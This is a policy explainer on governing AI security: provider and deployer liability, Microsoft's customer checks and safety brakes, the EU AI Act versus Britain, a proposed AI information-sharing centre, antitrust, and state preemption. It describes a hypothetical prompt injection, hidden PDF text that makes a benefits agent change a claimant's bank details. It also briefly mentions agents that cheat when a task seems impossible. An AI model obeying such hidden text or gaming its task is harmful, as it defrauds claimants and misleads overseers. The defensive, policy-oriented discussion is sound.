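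The blueprint would help hospitals and public agencies that can't afford good security teams. It would also help OpenAI, which offers cyber models to vetted defenders and would share the legal burden with its customers. Sharing that burden is uncomfortable because the best-known breach began in OpenAI's own tests, and a benefits agency that rents a model can't change how OpenAI trained it or monitor OpenAI's internal network.

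The phrase "systems they control" is a partial answer because it would make the agency responsible for its agent's permissions and OpenAI responsible for the model and the tests. But the law also has to specify who controls what, as ETSI's baseline does for developers and operators. Otherwise, each side could argue after a breach that the other was in control.

Microsoft divides the duties in a similar way and adds "Know Your Customer" checks, which banks use against money laundering. Companies that supply very large amounts of computing power, or special access to dangerous capabilities, would have to identify the customer and whoever ultimately controls the account. A hacker who rented computers through a shell company might fail this check. The companies would also watch for signs of serious misuse.

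Microsoft proposes that each AI agent have its own identity, a responsible owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task requires. Systems whose failure would be especially serious would also have a tested "safety brake" outside the model that could pause or shut down unauthorised activity.

These measures would favour large companies, including Microsoft, which runs a big cloud business and sells identity and security products. A small host would find customer checks expensive, and an independent researcher might not want to hand over personal documents. Microsoft replies that the checks should depend on the risk. A student who rents one chip for an afternoon shouldn't have to prove who funds the work. The scheme would need a clear threshold, and legislators would have to revise it as chips and models improve.

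### How the EU and Britain differ

The EU has put many of these powers into law. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that hold them. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these providers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

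The Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before a release. The developer in the example could launch its model in Europe if it had carried out its duties, and the AI Office could intervene afterwards. This avoids a queue for approval, but the intervention might come too late for a model whose weights anyone can download.

The EU's voluntary code of practice leaves many details to companies, with each developer writing its own safety and security framework. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework based mainly on the code, with sections on identifying risks and sorting them into tiers. METR warns that it doesn't believe the sample "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A company could therefore write a framework with all the expected headings and still protect its models badly, unless the AI Office checks the company's practices.

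The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in all member states and limits their freedom to pass different rules on the same subject. It excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which are left to member states. The American hazard-level proposal, by contrast, starts from national security and has its strictest penalties there.

Britain has a public testing body, the AI Security Institute, but no equivalent law. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed what is missing, including statutory powers to examine models, independent verification of safety claims, compulsory incident reports and a power to stop dangerous activity. For now, the institute can see a model before its release only if the developer cooperates.

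### How an AI-ISAC would work

A regulator that receives an incident report may take weeks to investigate it, and may have no right to pass it on. An information sharing and analysis centre for AI (AI-ISAC) would be there to warn other organisations quickly. Suppose Birch, one of the imaginary vendors of a benefits agent, discovers that white text in a PDF can make its agent change a claimant's bank details. The exchange might go like this:

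1. Birch sends the centre the hidden text, the affected versions of its agent and the measure that stopped the attack.
2. The centre's analysts remove the customer's name and check whether anybody else has reported the same text.
3. They mark the warning with a limit on who may see it. Many ISACs use the Traffic Light Protocol, in which red restricts a message to the people in the exchange and clear allows anyone to publish it.
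4. Alder, a competitor, searches its own logs for the text and reports whether its agent obeyed it.
5. The centre combines the two reports and warns the agencies that use either product.

The centre would depend on the shared vocabularies, because it would need a common format for the first step and the same name for the attack in both reports. It would also have to decide who can join. Developers may speak more freely in a small group, but hospitals and benefits agencies need the warnings and often see the damage first. One solution is to let developers discuss an unfixed flaw privately while deployers get a shorter notice on how to protect themselves.

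The American centre was still under discussion in February 2026, seven months after the government proposed it. The coordination group that the White House announced in July 2026 is narrower, since it concentrates on vulnerabilities that advanced AI finds in other software. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Birch could use that agreement only if it belonged to the forum.

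Microsoft recommends keeping three activities separate: compulsory reporting of defined critical incidents, joint work to contain an incident, and protected sharing of vulnerabilities, near misses and warning signs. An AI-ISAC would suit the protected sharing and could help with containment. If the same office also fined companies for late reports, Birch's lawyers might tell its engineers to say as little as possible. For incidents that cross borders, Microsoft also wants countries to agree on common information fields and compatible taxonomies, and to name national points of contact.

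### Liability and antitrust

A US law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, already protects some of this sharing. It shields companies from lawsuits over sharing "cyber threat indicators", such as malicious code or a method of defeating a security control. To qualify, companies must follow the Act's rules, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat. Federal and state authorities generally can't use what a company shares under the Act to regulate its lawful activities. Congress let the Act lapse in September 2025 and then revived it temporarily, so it is a poor basis for a permanent centre.

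Birch's hidden text would probably count as a threat indicator. A report that an agent cheats when a task seems impossible is a harder case, because it describes how a model tends to behave rather than a particular attack. Congress could extend the definition to cover such reports. The protection is also limited, since a claimant whose money went to a thief could still sue Birch over the theft.

That limit is sensible because, if sharing a warning erased all liability, a careless company could report a flaw to the centre and then leave it unfixed. A law could protect the warning itself and still hold Birch responsible for what it did next. The hazard-level proposal would penalise defence contractors that hide serious risks. The two ideas fit together because both encourage companies to disclose risks.

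Antitrust law is a separate concern because Alder and Birch are competitors. The 2015 Act generally allows companies to exchange threat indicators for cybersecurity purposes, but not to fix prices or divide up customers. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a 2014 policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The antitrust risk of Birch sharing a malicious PDF with Alder is therefore small.

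An agreement to delay a product is much riskier. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work does not have to wait for one. OpenAI still plans further proposals for "pacing the frontier", including collective action by the leading developers.

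When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance is quicker because it doesn't need an act of Congress, and it leaves less room for companies to disguise a cartel as a safety measure. But it covers only how regulators expect to act, and private plaintiffs can still sue, so it wouldn't have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. For an AI-ISAC, guidance that lists the technical details members may exchange should be enough. Companies that want to jointly delay models would probably need a law, or a regulator to order the delay.

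### What happens to state laws?

A federal law can set a ceiling, which overrides stricter state laws, or a floor, which leaves them in place. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If Congress set a 30-day deadline as a ceiling, developers could take the full 30 days to report to California. They would still have to report within 15 days if the federal deadline were a floor.

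Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, responds to six principles for legislation that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). He argues for a ceiling. He supports a federal framework only if it replaces state laws, because experience with other digital technologies has shown that a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". ARI and its allies want a floor, which would let states set stricter rules, so that Congress doesn't replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

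Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, although the company told The Next Web that the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would revise the text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. By December, opinion had moved towards a federal minimum that states could exceed, and none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would override stronger state laws.

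States are also still adding rules. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California unveiled proposals in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's implementation of its existing law, SB 53, to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Several of the largest developers are based in California, so a monitor the state placed in one of their laboratories could influence models used worldwide.

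A federal minimum standard would protect state experiments but wouldn't remove the duplicate paperwork. From January 2027, a developer could owe New York and California separate reports about the same event, with different deadlines. Congress could require every state to accept one federal form while letting states set shorter deadlines or stricter safeguards. Developers would fill in the facts once, and officials in different states could compare them. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced in the next one.
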